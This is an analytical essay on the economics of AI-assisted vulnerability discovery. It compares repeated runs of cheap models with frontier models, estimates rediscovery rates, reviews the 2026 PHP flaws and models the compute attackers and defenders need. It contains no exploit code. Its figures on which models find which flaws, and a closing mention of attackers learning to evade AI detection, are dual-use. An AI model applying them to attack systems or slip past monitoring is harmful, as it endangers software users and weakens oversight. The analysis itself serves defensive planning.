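Many defenders can't use the strongest models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration shut down access to Anthropic's Mythos 5, then let the company restore it for a limited group of approved organisations. A defender outside that group could try to compensate by running a weaker model more often, but whether this works depends on what makes the stronger model better.

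McFadyen and colleagues split progress between model generations into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks a model solves in at least two of five attempts. Efficiency is the number of output tokens it needs to solve a task within its reach, and reliability is how often its attempts at those tasks succeed. An operator can make up for low efficiency with more tokens and for low reliability with more attempts, but neither helps with a task the model can never solve.

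On the 71 capture-the-flag tasks, newer models improved in reach, reliability and efficiency. The gains in reach and reliability were largest on the hardest tasks. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that reach and reliability improved more consistently than efficiency across all six benchmarks they analysed. But hacking had one of the two largest gains in efficiency, and the gain remained when they compared only tasks that every model could solve.

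Counting a task as within reach only if a model solves it at least twice in five attempts probably makes the gap between model generations look harder to close than it is. A model that solves a task in 10% of attempts has only an 8% chance of meeting that threshold, but it would almost certainly solve the task at least once in 50 attempts. Five attempts per task are too few to show how much of the gap more attempts would close.

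### Many cheap scans of one program

Hacktron, which sells an AI code scanner, argues that running a small model repeatedly is better for most applications than running a large one once. In its example, a large model finds a flaw 90% of the time, while a small one finds it 50% of the time at a tenth of the price. Four runs of the small model would find the flaw 94% of the time for 40% of the large model's price.

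Hacktron tested this on oauth2-proxy, a program that handles logins for web applications. One of its researchers had used Claude Code to find two flaws that let an attacker get around the login, which took about $200 in tokens and one or two days of work. Hacktron then ran its scanner six to ten times with each of eight models and counted how often each flaw appeared in the findings. The last column of the table gives the cost of running the scanner enough times to have at least a 90% chance of finding each flaw, assuming the observed rates are the true ones.

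| Model | First flaw found | Second flaw found | Findings per run | Cost per run | Cost for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 260 | $79 | $158 (2 runs) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1,120 | $122 | $732 (6 runs) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 390 | $55 | $110 (2 runs) |
| GPT-5.4 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 30 | $12 | $60 (5 runs) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 490 | $10 | $30 (3 runs) |
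| GPT-5.4 nano | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 78 | $2.80 | $62 (22 runs) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 180 | $7.30 | never found the first flaw |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 264 | $3.70 | $3.70 (1 run) |

Several small models come out cheaper than the large ones. Flash Lite had the best result, but Hacktron's developers had used it while building the scanner and may have unintentionally tuned their prompts to it. The estimate for GPT-5.4 nano is also very uncertain, because one success in ten runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.25% to 45%. At the low end, an operator would need about 920 runs, costing nearly $2,600.

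The costs also exclude checking the findings, because Hacktron counted them before its validation step. Three runs of GPT-5.4 mini produce about 1,470 findings and five runs of GPT-5.4 produce about 150, though some would repeat between runs. The smaller model saves $30 in tokens but could leave over 1,000 more findings to check. At the labour rates in the Contrast study, checking a single finding by hand would cost more than that.

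Hacktron accepts that large models may be necessary for complex software such as browsers and operating-system kernels. Its test used only two flaws in one fairly small program, so it can't show whether large models are needed there.

### Small models on flaws that Mythos Preview had found

AISLE makes a similar argument about harder targets. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes tests of eight small or inexpensive models on the 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised. All eight found it, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder. Only one of the eight models explained it fully, and another classified the code as secure.

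The models had a large head start. For the FreeBSD test, Fort gave them the function that contained the flaw, so they didn't have to search the rest of the operating system. He also told them that the function processed data arriving over the network, including a length value set by the sender. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* makes this objection, and Fort himself writes that the tests don't measure a search of a whole project. He argues that a well-designed system can narrow down the code first, and that cheap models can then examine far more of it than an expensive one could.

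A more serious problem is that the models often flagged repaired code as vulnerable. After a reader pointed out that one of the models still reported a flaw in the repaired FreeBSD function, Fort gave six models the flawed and repaired versions, three times each. They flagged the flawed version in all 18 runs and the repaired version in 12 of 18. Only one model was right every time. The first test did not reveal this problem, because a model that called every function vulnerable would have passed it.

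If one function in 1,000 contained a flaw and a model wrongly flagged two-thirds of the others, a search would produce 666 false reports for each real one. The rate is probably lower on ordinary code, which resembles flawed code less closely than a repaired function does. Fort concludes that the system around the model has to remove these errors, which again shifts some of the work from searching to checking.

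In the comments on the critical essay, Fort distinguishes these "toy experiments" from AISLE's real searches of projects such as curl, FreeBSD and OpenSSL. AISLE says it has found more than 180 catalogued flaws in over 30 projects since mid-2025. That record is much better evidence that defenders can find serious flaws without Mythos Preview. It is weaker evidence that small models can find them, because AISLE used a range of models, including some of Anthropic's.

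### Discovery and exploitation may have different gaps

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 hacking benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing. Mythos Preview scored about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead.

Epoch AI could not measure discovery in the same way, because the available benchmarks for finding flaws in source code were too easy for current models. It instead counted the serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations. The count exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April 2026 and 262% in May, after Mythos Preview became available. But spending on searches rose at the same time, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in discovery is mostly that it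 produces fewer false positives and assesses severity better.

Part of Epoch AI's case rests on the first Mythos scan of curl, which found one vulnerability. Epoch AI reads this as a sign that earlier tools had already found whatever Mythos Preview would have found, but curl's many later fixes suggest that the scan missed much of what remained.

If stronger models lead ordinary ones by more in exploitation than in discovery, defenders with ordinary models are better off than the hacking benchmarks suggest, because they can fix a flaw without being able to exploit it. However, they may dismiss a flaw as harmless because their own model can't exploit it, even though an attacker's model can.

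Attackers who rely on open-weight models, which they can run without a provider monitoring their use or refusing requests, also face a gap. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. Results on The Last Ones fit this estimate, since Kimi K3 did about as well in July as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February.

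A defender with early access to a frontier model therefore has a lead of several months over such attackers, but the backlog at Project Glasswing suggests that the defender may need all of that time for patching. The lead disappears if attackers can get the closed models to help them. It may also be longer or shorter for any particular flaw, because AISI's estimate is based on exercises.

### How often people rediscovered flaws before AI

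Two equally capable searches may still find different flaws. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often separate parties found the same ones when people did most of the searching. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart studied more than 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret to exploit them. They estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris examined records of more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome and Android. They estimated that two or more parties independently find 15% to 20% of flaws within a year.

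The results differ partly because the studies could observe different things. Ablon and Bogart saw a rediscovery only if the flaw became public, so they missed any flaw that a second group found and also kept secret. Herr and colleagues used developers' records, which can show that several people reported the same flaw before a fix came out. The studies also covered different kinds of flaws. People who look for flaws in popular products to earn rewards tend to search the same places and report what is easiest to find, whereas a group that collects secret exploits has reason to prefer flaws that others are likely to miss.

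A defender also needs to know what share of the flaws an attacker would find are among its own finds. Suppose a defender fixes 100 flaws, an attacker would have found ten, and eight of those ten are among the 100. The defender has removed 80% of what the attacker could have used, even though only 8% of the defender's finds overlap with the attacker's. A defender can therefore be well protected even if the rediscovery rate among its finds is low. Ablon and Bogart's figure is closer to what a defender needs, because they started from flaws that an attacker might hold and asked how many others had made public.

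### Agreement between AI searches

Two runs of the same model agree more often than their low success rates might suggest, because both tend to find the easy flaws. If a single run finds a given flaw with probability p, and runs are independent, the share of one run's finds that a second run also makes is

average of p² / average of p.

If a program's flaws have the same spread of success rates as the tasks in the earlier log-scale example, one run finds 11% of all the flaws but half of those that another run finds. The table covers larger searches and gives the share of flaws found by the attacker that the defender also finds.

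| Defender's runs | Attacker makes 1 run | Attacker makes 10 runs | Attacker makes 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 31% | 19% |
| 10 | 91% | 77% | 55% |
| 100 | 99% | 97% | 87% |

Even at 87%, a serious problem can remain. If the program contained 100 such flaws and each side made 100 runs, the attacker would find about seven that the defender missed.

Real scans give mixed evidence on whether repeated searches find the same flaws. Contrast's repeated scans shared few of their findings, while repeated successes in the Android tests almost always involved the same flaw. The most likely explanation is that Contrast counted every report, including false ones, while the Android tests counted only confirmed attacks. The Android agents could also stop after one successful attack, so those tests provide little evidence on whether searches for every flaw would agree.

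Using different models can reduce the overlap between the flaws that attackers and defenders find. In Hacktron's test, one run of GPT-5.4 mini would find 1.3 of the two flaws on average. If an attacker made that run, a defender would catch about 87% of what it found with one run of Claude Opus 4.6, and about 65% with one run of GPT-5.4 mini. Ten runs of Claude Haiku 4.5 would catch only about 45%, because Haiku never found the first flaw. These figures rest on two flaws and a few runs, but they show why extra runs don't help when the defender's model can't find a flaw that the attacker's model can.

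A defender can't know which model an attacker will use, so spreading a budget over several models may be worthwhile. The Android results give this some support, because the five agents together found more distinct flaws than the best agent alone, although they also made more attempts.

### The PHP flaws of 2026

The best-known recent case of rediscovery involves PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, by one estimate. On 21 October 2026, its developers patched two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

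At least three teams had found the underlying problem that August. OKDIARIO's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* gives dates from the finders' own timelines. On 1 August, a researcher at the security company Calif found several ways to attack PHP, and Calif reported the first flaw on 11 August. Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found it on 19 August and reported it on 24 August. According to @IT's *PHP重大脆弱性は「始まり」に過ぎない？*, OpenAI independently reported the same cause on the same day as Calif.

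The teams worked separately, but both used GPT-5.6 Sol. Calif was taking part in an OpenAI programme. Wiz also used Google's Gemini 4 Argon and gives that model most of the credit. The case therefore doesn't show that two unrelated models found the same flaw.

A human at Calif also decided where the model should look, building on a similar bug from 2004, according to the consultant Daniel Card in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*. Wiz was also investigating longstanding weaknesses, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Critical PHP flaws prompt urgent warning for website owners*. Two teams that start from the same known weakness are much more likely to find the same flaw than two that search all of PHP.

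According to @IT, PHP's own developers had seen signs of one of the flaws in 2024. Nobody knew how to attack it, and the proposed fixes risked breaking existing programs, so the developers worked on clearer problems first. Sagi Tzadik of Wiz told WIRED that the flaw went unaddressed because an attacker could not use it, "at least, not a human one", according to The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell*. The important change between 2024 and 2026 was therefore in the ability to exploit the flaw. A defender who gave the 2024 finding to a 2026 model could have learned that the flaw was urgent without searching for it again.

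The patch came 71 days after Calif's first report, and at least one other team found the flaw during that time. PHP is a large project with only one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors, according to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Details leaked shortly before the planned release. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, and millions more followed. About three weeks later, ITPro reported only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Attackers could work from the published details, so these attacks aren't evidence that anyone else found the flaw independently.

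Rediscovery can also happen after a fix. Calif describes using Claude to help build an exploit for a flaw in QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. Calif later learned that someone had already reported the flaw and that the developers had fixed it in version 11 but not in the version 10 releases, so users of those releases were still exposed.

### Why such cases don't give a rate

Estimating the rediscovery rate requires a count of the flaws that only one team found, and the press rarely reports those. If a second team rediscovered 1% of 1,000 flaws found by AI teams, there would be ten cases like PHP to report. At 20% there would be 200, but the press might still cover only the most dramatic few. Important software also attracts more searchers, so overlap is probably more common in PHP than in an obscure library.

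The number of recorded rediscoveries also depends on how quickly developers fix flaws. If they fix a flaw within a week, others have little time to report it, even if they search just as much. Public records also omit the cases that matter most, in which attackers found a flaw and kept quiet.

Developers' own records could give a better estimate of how often different searchers find the same flaw. @IT reports that the PHP team published 15 vulnerabilities from July 2026 and also handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce. The team could make this estimate if it counted the duplicates separately and recorded who had found each flaw and how. The duplicates in Anthropic's ledger can't be used this way because they are repeats within Anthropic's own search.

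A controlled test would be more informative still. Two teams with different models and known budgets could search the same program at the same time, without sharing results, and then compare their confirmed flaws. This would measure overlap directly and give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If each team found 50 flaws and they had 25 in common, a standard method for estimating animal populations from repeated captures would give a total of 50 × 50 / 25 = 100. That estimate would probably be too low, because both teams find easy flaws more often than hard ones.

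### Does searching use up the supply of flaws?

In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?*, Rescorla (2005) questioned whether searching for flaws made software safer. If a program contains so many flaws that attackers and defenders rarely find the same ones, fixing a few hardly reduces the attacker's chances, and publishing the fixes helps attackers target unpatched machines. He looked in public vulnerability records for a decline in discoveries as programs aged, but could not rule out a constant rate over long periods.

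A constant rate of discovery doesn't prove that the supply of flaws is inexhaustible, because more searchers and better tools can offset the growing difficulty of finding each flaw, as with curl. The rise in published vulnerabilities in 2026 is hard to interpret for the same reason.

In theory, the easy flaws run out quickly when the program and model are fixed. In the log-scale example, a defender who makes ten runs and fixes every flaw they find reduces the yield of an attacker's first run by 91%. Jake Williams, a security expert quoted by WIRED, expects more old bugs to surface but thinks "there's only so much of this low-hanging fruit".

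In practice, both the program and the model change. Developers add new code, and a patch may leave related flaws in place. Two days after the PHP release, the project published an advisory for another flaw that affected fully patched versions. New models also seem to find old flaws that earlier models missed, as in the second Firefox search, although a larger budget may explain part of that result. A defender who has found everything one model can find should expect to search the same code again when a stronger model becomes available.

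## From return curves to exchange ratios

More compute finds more flaws, but defenders still have to decide how much to spend when attackers can spend more too. In April 2026, Drew Breunig argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* that to secure a system, defenders must spend more tokens looking for exploits than attackers will. He compared this to proof of work, which some cryptocurrencies use to decide who adds the next block of transactions. Computers compete to solve a puzzle by repeated guessing, so those with the most computing power win most often.

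### Must defenders outspend attackers?

Breunig based his claim on AISI's April results from The Last Ones, the simulated corporate network, where Mythos Preview completed three of ten attacks. He put the cost at $12,500 per attempt. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) traces this figure to AISI's limit of 100 million tokens multiplied by the price of Mythos Preview's output, $125 per million. But most of an agent's tokens are input, which cost $25 per million on that model, or less if cached. AISI later estimated that a run of the same length cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview's list prices were five times as high, so its runs probably cost around $425 each, about a thirtieth of Breunig's figure.

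The error doesn't refute his argument, because cheaper tokens help both sides. It does mean that many more attackers can afford to take part.

A more serious problem is that Breunig draws a conclusion about searching software for unknown flaws from The Last Ones, which tests attacks on a network. The test also had no defender, so it can't show how much defensive spending would offset the attacker's.

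Breunig also reads the steady progress up to 100 million tokens as a lack of diminishing returns, but on a log-linear curve each equal gain takes more tokens than the last. This may be true for both attacker and defender, and the defender needs to search far enough that the attacker can find few remaining flaws within its budget.

The programmer Salvatore Sanfilippo, who blogs as antirez, objects to the comparison with proof of work. Enough guesses will solve a proof-of-work hash puzzle, but a weak model may never find a given flaw, however many times it is run. Different runs explore different ideas at first, but the model eventually runs out of new ones, and further runs are then limited by its intelligence. He concludes that better models and earlier access to them will matter more than the amount of hardware.

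His example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. To understand it, a model has to combine three facts about the code that each look harmless alone. Sanfilippo says that the weak models he tried sometimes reported one or two of these facts as bugs but never saw how they fit together. Somewhat stronger models were less likely to report any bug, because they made fewer false guesses and still missed the real problem.

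Sanfilippo doesn't give the number of runs, and one of the small models Fort tested did explain this flaw fully, though with a head start. "Never" may therefore be too strong, but Sanfilippo's objection holds in practice if a weak model succeeds so rarely that running it until it does would cost too much. Breunig's rule can only work for flaws that the defender's model has a realistic chance of finding.

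### How the balance changes as both sides spend more

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. Earlier writers on military strategy often described the balance as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, a fixed ratio implies that $6 million would overcome a $2 million defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio can depend on how much the two sides spend.

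They illustrate this with a wall along a border. A wall that covers half the border is nearly useless, because the attacker can go around it. Doubling the defender's spending closes the gap and makes the wall far more than twice as effective.

For software, they consider an attacker who wants zero-days, here meaning flaws that the attacker has found and the defender hasn't. A program contains N flaws, and one unit of effort finds one flaw on average until none are left. If the attacker spends A and the defender spends D, the expected number of zero-days is

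min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N.

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal spending, the result rises and then falls:

| Effort by each side | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender missed | Expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
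| 7 | 7 | 30% | 2.1 |
| 9 | 9 | 10% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the term "offensive-then-defensive scaling" for cases where extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later. At low levels of effort, the two sides tend to find different flaws, so the attacker can use ones the defender has missed. At high levels, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and few remain for the attacker.

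The exchange ratio changes as the attacker's effort increases. Suppose the defender wants to hold the attacker to one expected zero-day. The defender needs no effort against one unit of attacker effort, five units against two, and nine units against ten. Offsetting the attacker's second unit therefore takes five units of defender effort, while offsetting the next eight takes only four more in total.

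The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws and that finding flaws doesn't get harder. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that allowing for correlated discoveries or diminishing returns does not change the basic pattern. Correlation favours the defender, and they suggest that automated tools may find the same flaws as each other more often than people do. The evidence on rediscovery by AI agents is still too limited to confirm this.

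The defensive phase requires that the defender can cover nearly every possible point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defence, where interceptors sometimes miss and can get in each other's way. If each interceptor has the same chance of missing, doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number of missiles that get through. Software would resemble this case if developers added flaws as fast as defenders removed them.

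### A simple exchange ratio for finding flaws

The calculation below is an illustration, not a published estimate. It replaces Garfinkel and Dafoe's constant returns with the log-linear curve that theory predicts when flaws differ widely in difficulty.

The defender searches a program first, with compute D, and fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker then searches the repaired program with compute A and needs to find only one flaw. Both use the same model, and a search with compute C finds a given flaw with probability 1 − e^(−λC), where λ is that flaw's discovery rate. The discovery rates are spread evenly on a log scale, with an average of r flaws in each e-fold (about 2.7-fold) range of rates. A search therefore finds about r more flaws when its compute grows e-fold, or about 0.7r more when its compute doubles.

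The attacker gains from a flaw only if the defender missed it and the attacker finds it, which has the probability

e^(−λD) × (1 − e^(−λA)) = e^(−λD) − e^(−λ(D + A)).

This is also the chance that the flaw would turn up only when one searcher raised their compute from D to D + A. In effect, the attacker continues the search where the defender stopped. On a log-linear curve, the extra compute finds r × ln((D + A) / D) flaws on average. If the flaws occur independently, so that their number follows a Poisson distribution, the chance of finding none is e raised to minus that average. The chance that the attacker finds at least one is therefore

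1 − (D / (D + A))^r.

With r = 1 and equal spending, the attacker succeeds half the time. To reduce the risk to 10%, D / (D + A) has to be 90%, so the defender must spend nine times as much as the attacker. With r = 5 and equal spending, the attacker succeeds 97% of the time, and the defender must spend about 47 times as much as the attacker to reduce the risk to 10%.

| Flaws per factor of e (r) | Risk with equal spending | Defender compute per unit of attacker compute, for a 10% risk | For a 1% risk |
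|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 10% | 1 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 29% | 4.3 | 49 |
| 1 | 50% | 9 | 99 |
| 5 | 97% | 47 | 497 |

Both sides have the same return curve in every row, but the ratio is close to one only in the first row. The attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed, and the ratio gets much worse for the defender as the acceptable level of risk falls. Breunig's rule that defenders must spend more than attackers is therefore too weak for most of these cases, since spending 10% more would satisfy the rule but hardly reduce the risk.

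The value of r is very uncertain. If the findings in Anthropic's OpenBSD search followed a log-linear curve, each doubling would have added three or four findings, giving an r of about 5. But r should count only flaws that are enough for the attacker's purpose. If one finding in 36 were enough, r would be about 0.15, and equal spending would hold the risk to 10%. The ratio needed to hold the risk to that level could therefore be 1 or 47, depending on what the attacker needs.

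In this model, doubling both budgets leaves the risk unchanged, because only the ratio of D to A matters. The rise and fall that Garfinkel and Dafoe describe disappears because an endless log-even spread always contains harder flaws to find. Real programs have a finite number of flaws, and adding that limit to the model restores the defensive phase.

### Better information and cheaper compute

If each unit of the defender's compute achieves as much as k units of the attacker's, the required ratio falls by a factor of k. With r = 1 and a 10% risk, a ninefold advantage would lower the ratio from 9 to 1.

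Knowing the code could provide such an advantage. In Heelan's Linux test, giving o3 only the relevant part of the code cut the input tokens per success about 30-fold, although the token count for the larger body of code rests on one success. A developer who knows where past mistakes occurred may save a similar amount. Having the source code gives developers less of an advantage when the program is open source, since attackers have it too. Even when a program is closed, attackers may not be slowed much by lacking the source code. Mythos Preview triggered 18 of 21 Windows flaws without source code, though it had the patches as a guide.

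Cheaper tokens change the ratio in dollars but not in compute. On AISI's easier hacking tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 cost about 45 times as much per success as DeepSeek V4-Pro. If a defender used Claude and an attacker used DeepSeek, and both found flaws equally well per token of search, a compute ratio of nine could become a dollar ratio of about 400. The defender could avoid this increase by using DeepSeek too.

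The cost of checking findings is harder for defenders to avoid. In the WordPress search, checking each flaw by hand cost roughly two to four times as much as the compute. If that ratio applied here, the defender would pay for nine units of compute plus checking labour worth another 18 to 36 units. An attacker also has to check findings, but can stop after the first one that works.

### When the stock of flaws is finite

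The table assumes that the log-even spread ends at a hardest flaw. It gives the defender's compute as a multiple of the average compute needed to find that flaw, and shows the risk from an attacker with equal or unlimited compute.

| Defender's spending | r = 1, equal attacker | r = 1, unlimited attacker | r = 5, equal attacker | r = 5, unlimited attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 84% | 95% | almost 100% |
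| 1 | 16% | 20% | 57% | 67% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.3% | 6.1% | 6.3% |

A defender who can use three times the compute needed, on average, to find the hardest flaw no longer has to match the attacker's compute, because almost no flaws will be left to find. Extra attacker compute then achieves little, and the exchange ratio falls towards zero. This is the strongest reason to expect that large increases in compute could eventually favour defenders.

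A defender can't tell how hard the hardest remaining flaw is to find. A search that finds nothing new could mean that the program has no flaws left, or that the next one would take ten times as much compute to find.

New code also keeps adding flaws. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a program in which flaws continually arrive and then disappear through repair or attack. In one example, AI speeds up both attack and defence fourfold. The number of open flaws follows the same pattern as before, but successful attacks become more frequent because everything happens faster. Attacks per year can therefore rise even when the balance between the two sides is stable.

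### When the attacker has a stronger model

A stronger model can change the ratio in two ways. First, it may find the same flaws with less compute. If the attacker's model needs a tenth as much for every flaw, the attacker's budget is effectively ten times as large, and the defender needs 90 units instead of nine. That is expensive, but the defender can still keep up by spending more.

The other possibility is Sanfilippo's, that the stronger model finds flaws that the defender's model can't find at all. If the attacker's search would turn up an average of h such flaws, the risk becomes

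1 − e^(−h) × (D / (D + A))^r.

Increasing D can't bring the risk below 1 − e^(−h), where h is the average number of flaws out of the defender's reach. This minimum is nearly 10% when h is 0.1 and 39% when h is 0.5, and flaws the defender could have found but missed would add to it. For any target below the minimum, the exchange ratio is infinite, and the defender needs a better model or some other protection.

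The gap can also favour a defender with a frontier model when the attacker has to use an open-weight one. Later figures on writing exploits fit AISI's July estimate that this lead lasts only four to seven months. Crosley reports that in September Anthropic found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on a public benchmark, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 came out about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lead in finding flaws may be longer or shorter.

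### Many users and many attackers

When many organisations use the same software, one fix can protect all of them. If 1,000 users share the cost of a search with nine times the attacker's budget, each pays less than 1% of what the attacker spends. For this reason, Simon Willison (2026) argues in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, a short post about Breunig's essay, that AI makes open-source libraries more valuable. A company that has an AI agent write its own replacement for a library has to pay for the whole search itself.

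But an exploit for shared software also works against many victims, as Breunig points out. If attackers spend 1,000 times as much on a library with 1,000 users as they would on one company's private code, the users must together spend 9,000 units. That is nine each, the same as for private code, so sharing saves nothing. Sharing saves money only if attackers' spending grows more slowly than the number of users. If their spending grew with the square root of the number of users, each user's share would be about 0.3 units.

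The users also have to pay. A company benefits from a safer library whether or not it contributes, so each company has a reason to leave the cost to others.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) analyses repairs that block a whole family of related attacks. In its simplest case, each round of testing picks one possible attack at random. With 1,000 possible attacks that each need a separate repair, it takes about 7,500 rounds on average to find and block them all. If the attacks fall into 100 families of ten and each repair blocks a whole family, it takes about 520. The model covers attacks on AI systems, but the same reasoning supports protections that remove a whole class of software flaws.

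Additional attackers have the opposite effect. If ten attackers each spend A on separate searches, together they have the same chance of finding a usable flaw as one attacker who spends 10A. The defender must spend 90A to limit their combined chance of success to 10%. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that defenders have long relied on "attacker scarcity", meaning that sophisticated attacks needed rare skills and a lot of time. If AI weakens that limit, the number of attackers could matter more than any one attacker's budget.

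Independent researchers who report the flaws they find also count towards the defender's total. For a popular program, the relevant comparison is therefore between everyone who searches it to get flaws fixed and everyone who searches it to exploit them.

### When flaws remain unpatched

The calculation so far assumes the defender fixes every flaw it finds before the attacker arrives. In practice, many fixes come late or never reach users.

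Suppose r = 1 and the attacker makes 100 runs on a program whose easiest flaws take about one run to find. Without any defence, the attacker would find about 5.2 flaws. The table shows what happens if some share of the flaws the defender found is still open.

| Share of found flaws still open | Risk when the defender spends nine times as much | Lowest possible risk, with unlimited search | Defender compute per unit of attacker compute, for a 10% risk |
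|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 9 |
| 1% | 14% | 5% | 18 |
| 2% | 19% | 9.8% | about 570 |
| 5% | 30% | 23% | impossible |

Leaving 1% of the flaws open doubles the amount of search the defender needs. If 5% stay open, no amount of searching can bring the risk down to 10%. The easy flaws cause most of this risk because nearly every attacker finds them, so a defender can reduce the risk faster by first fixing the flaws that its own repeated searches find most often, as long as those flaws are serious.

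By November, maintainers had patched only 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. That share can't go directly into the table, because many of those flaws may be harmless or useless to an attacker. But if a project has patched a similarly small share of its exploitable flaws, another dollar spent on search would do almost nothing to protect its users until someone clears the backlog.

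### What an exploit is worth

The ratios above take the attacker's budget as given, but an attacker who wants to make money will spend only while the search is likely to be profitable. Breunig makes this point when he writes that the market value of an exploit sets the cost of security.

With r = 1, an attacker who expects to earn V from an exploit spends A on search and gains V × A / (D + A) on average. When A is small, each dollar of search returns about V / D dollars. If the defender has already spent V or more, even the first dollar loses money, so the attacker has no reason to begin. For other values of r, the defender has to spend r × V to deter the attacker. An exploit worth $3 million would require $3 million of defensive search if r is 1, or $15 million if r is 5.

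This threshold stays the same however many attackers there are, as long as each pays for their own search. It doesn't apply to attackers who want something other than profit. A government, for example, may value access to one target far above the market price.

Majumdar and Chavan reach a similar result with a different model, in which attacker and defender search for the same vulnerability at the same time. The attacker's chance of finding it first is the attacker's discovery rate divided by the sum of both rates, which is the same formula as in the illustration with r = 1. They then add the time the defender takes to repair the system after a break-in, during which the attacker keeps earning.

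In their model, the attacker gives up when the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold. Repairing twice as fast therefore halves the discovery rate needed to deter the attacker. Breunig's rule leaves out repair speed, although increasing it may cost less than doubling a search that already has diminishing returns.

When both sides pay the same to increase their discovery rate and the repair speed is fixed, Majumdar and Chavan's formula implies that full deterrence is worth paying for only if a break-in costs the defender at least twice what it earns the attacker. This is probably true of ransomware that shuts down a hospital, but less often true of simple theft.

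### Why live intrusions need a different model

An intruder's failed attempt inside a network can set off an alarm, and the defender can then remove the intruder without finding the flaw that let them in. An exchange ratio for finding flaws is therefore of little use for working out how to stop hostile AI agents already in a network.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) models a target with n layers of defence, such as passwords, restricted permissions and monitoring. Each attempt to get past a layer succeeds with probability p, and a broken layer stays broken unless the defender notices the attacker. The defender notices each attempt with probability d. When that happens, the attacker has to leave and the defender repairs every layer.

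An attacker fails an average of n(1 − p) / p times before getting past all the layers. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers, each of which takes an average of 20 attempts to break, and the defender notices 5% of attempts. He calculates that the chance of any of them getting through is below 5%.

However, his formula treats every attacker as needing the average number of attempts. Some attackers get lucky and break through much sooner, and among 100,000 attackers the lucky ones matter most. If the number of attempts varies as the model's own probabilities imply, an attacker gets past one layer unnoticed with probability

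p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)),

which is 51% in this example. The chance of passing all 15 layers is then about 1 in 22,000, so at least one of the 100,000 attackers almost certainly succeeds.

| Layers | Attempts noticed | Attackers | Risk by Lohn's formula | Risk allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 5% | 100,000 | 4.4% | 99% |
| 15 | 10% | 100,000 | about 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |
| 22 | 5% | 100,000 | 0.005% | 4.1% |
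| 22 | 5% | 200,000 | 0.01% | 8.0% |
| 30 | 5% | 100,000 | about 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |

Lohn's main conclusion still holds after this correction. Each extra layer cuts an attacker's chances by nearly half, so one more layer offsets almost twice as many attackers, and about ten more offset 1,000 times as many. In the search model, by contrast, a defender facing 1,000 times as many attackers would need 1,000 times as much compute.

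The result depends heavily on the layers being independent. If one stolen administrator password opens several layers, those layers count as one. An attacker who learns to avoid alarms also benefits as much as if the defender had removed layers. With 22 layers, reducing the share of attempts noticed from 5% to 2.5% would raise the risk from 4.1% to almost 100%.

Lohn keeps the chance of detection fixed, while *The Adversarial Discount* (Bono, 2026) lets attackers reduce it by investing in ways around the defences. The more a defender relies on AI detection, the more an attacker gains by learning to evade it. Bono finds that sharing information can counter part of this advantage. If a warning from one part of a network fully improves detection everywhere else, adding places to attack no longer makes each unit of defensive spending less effective.

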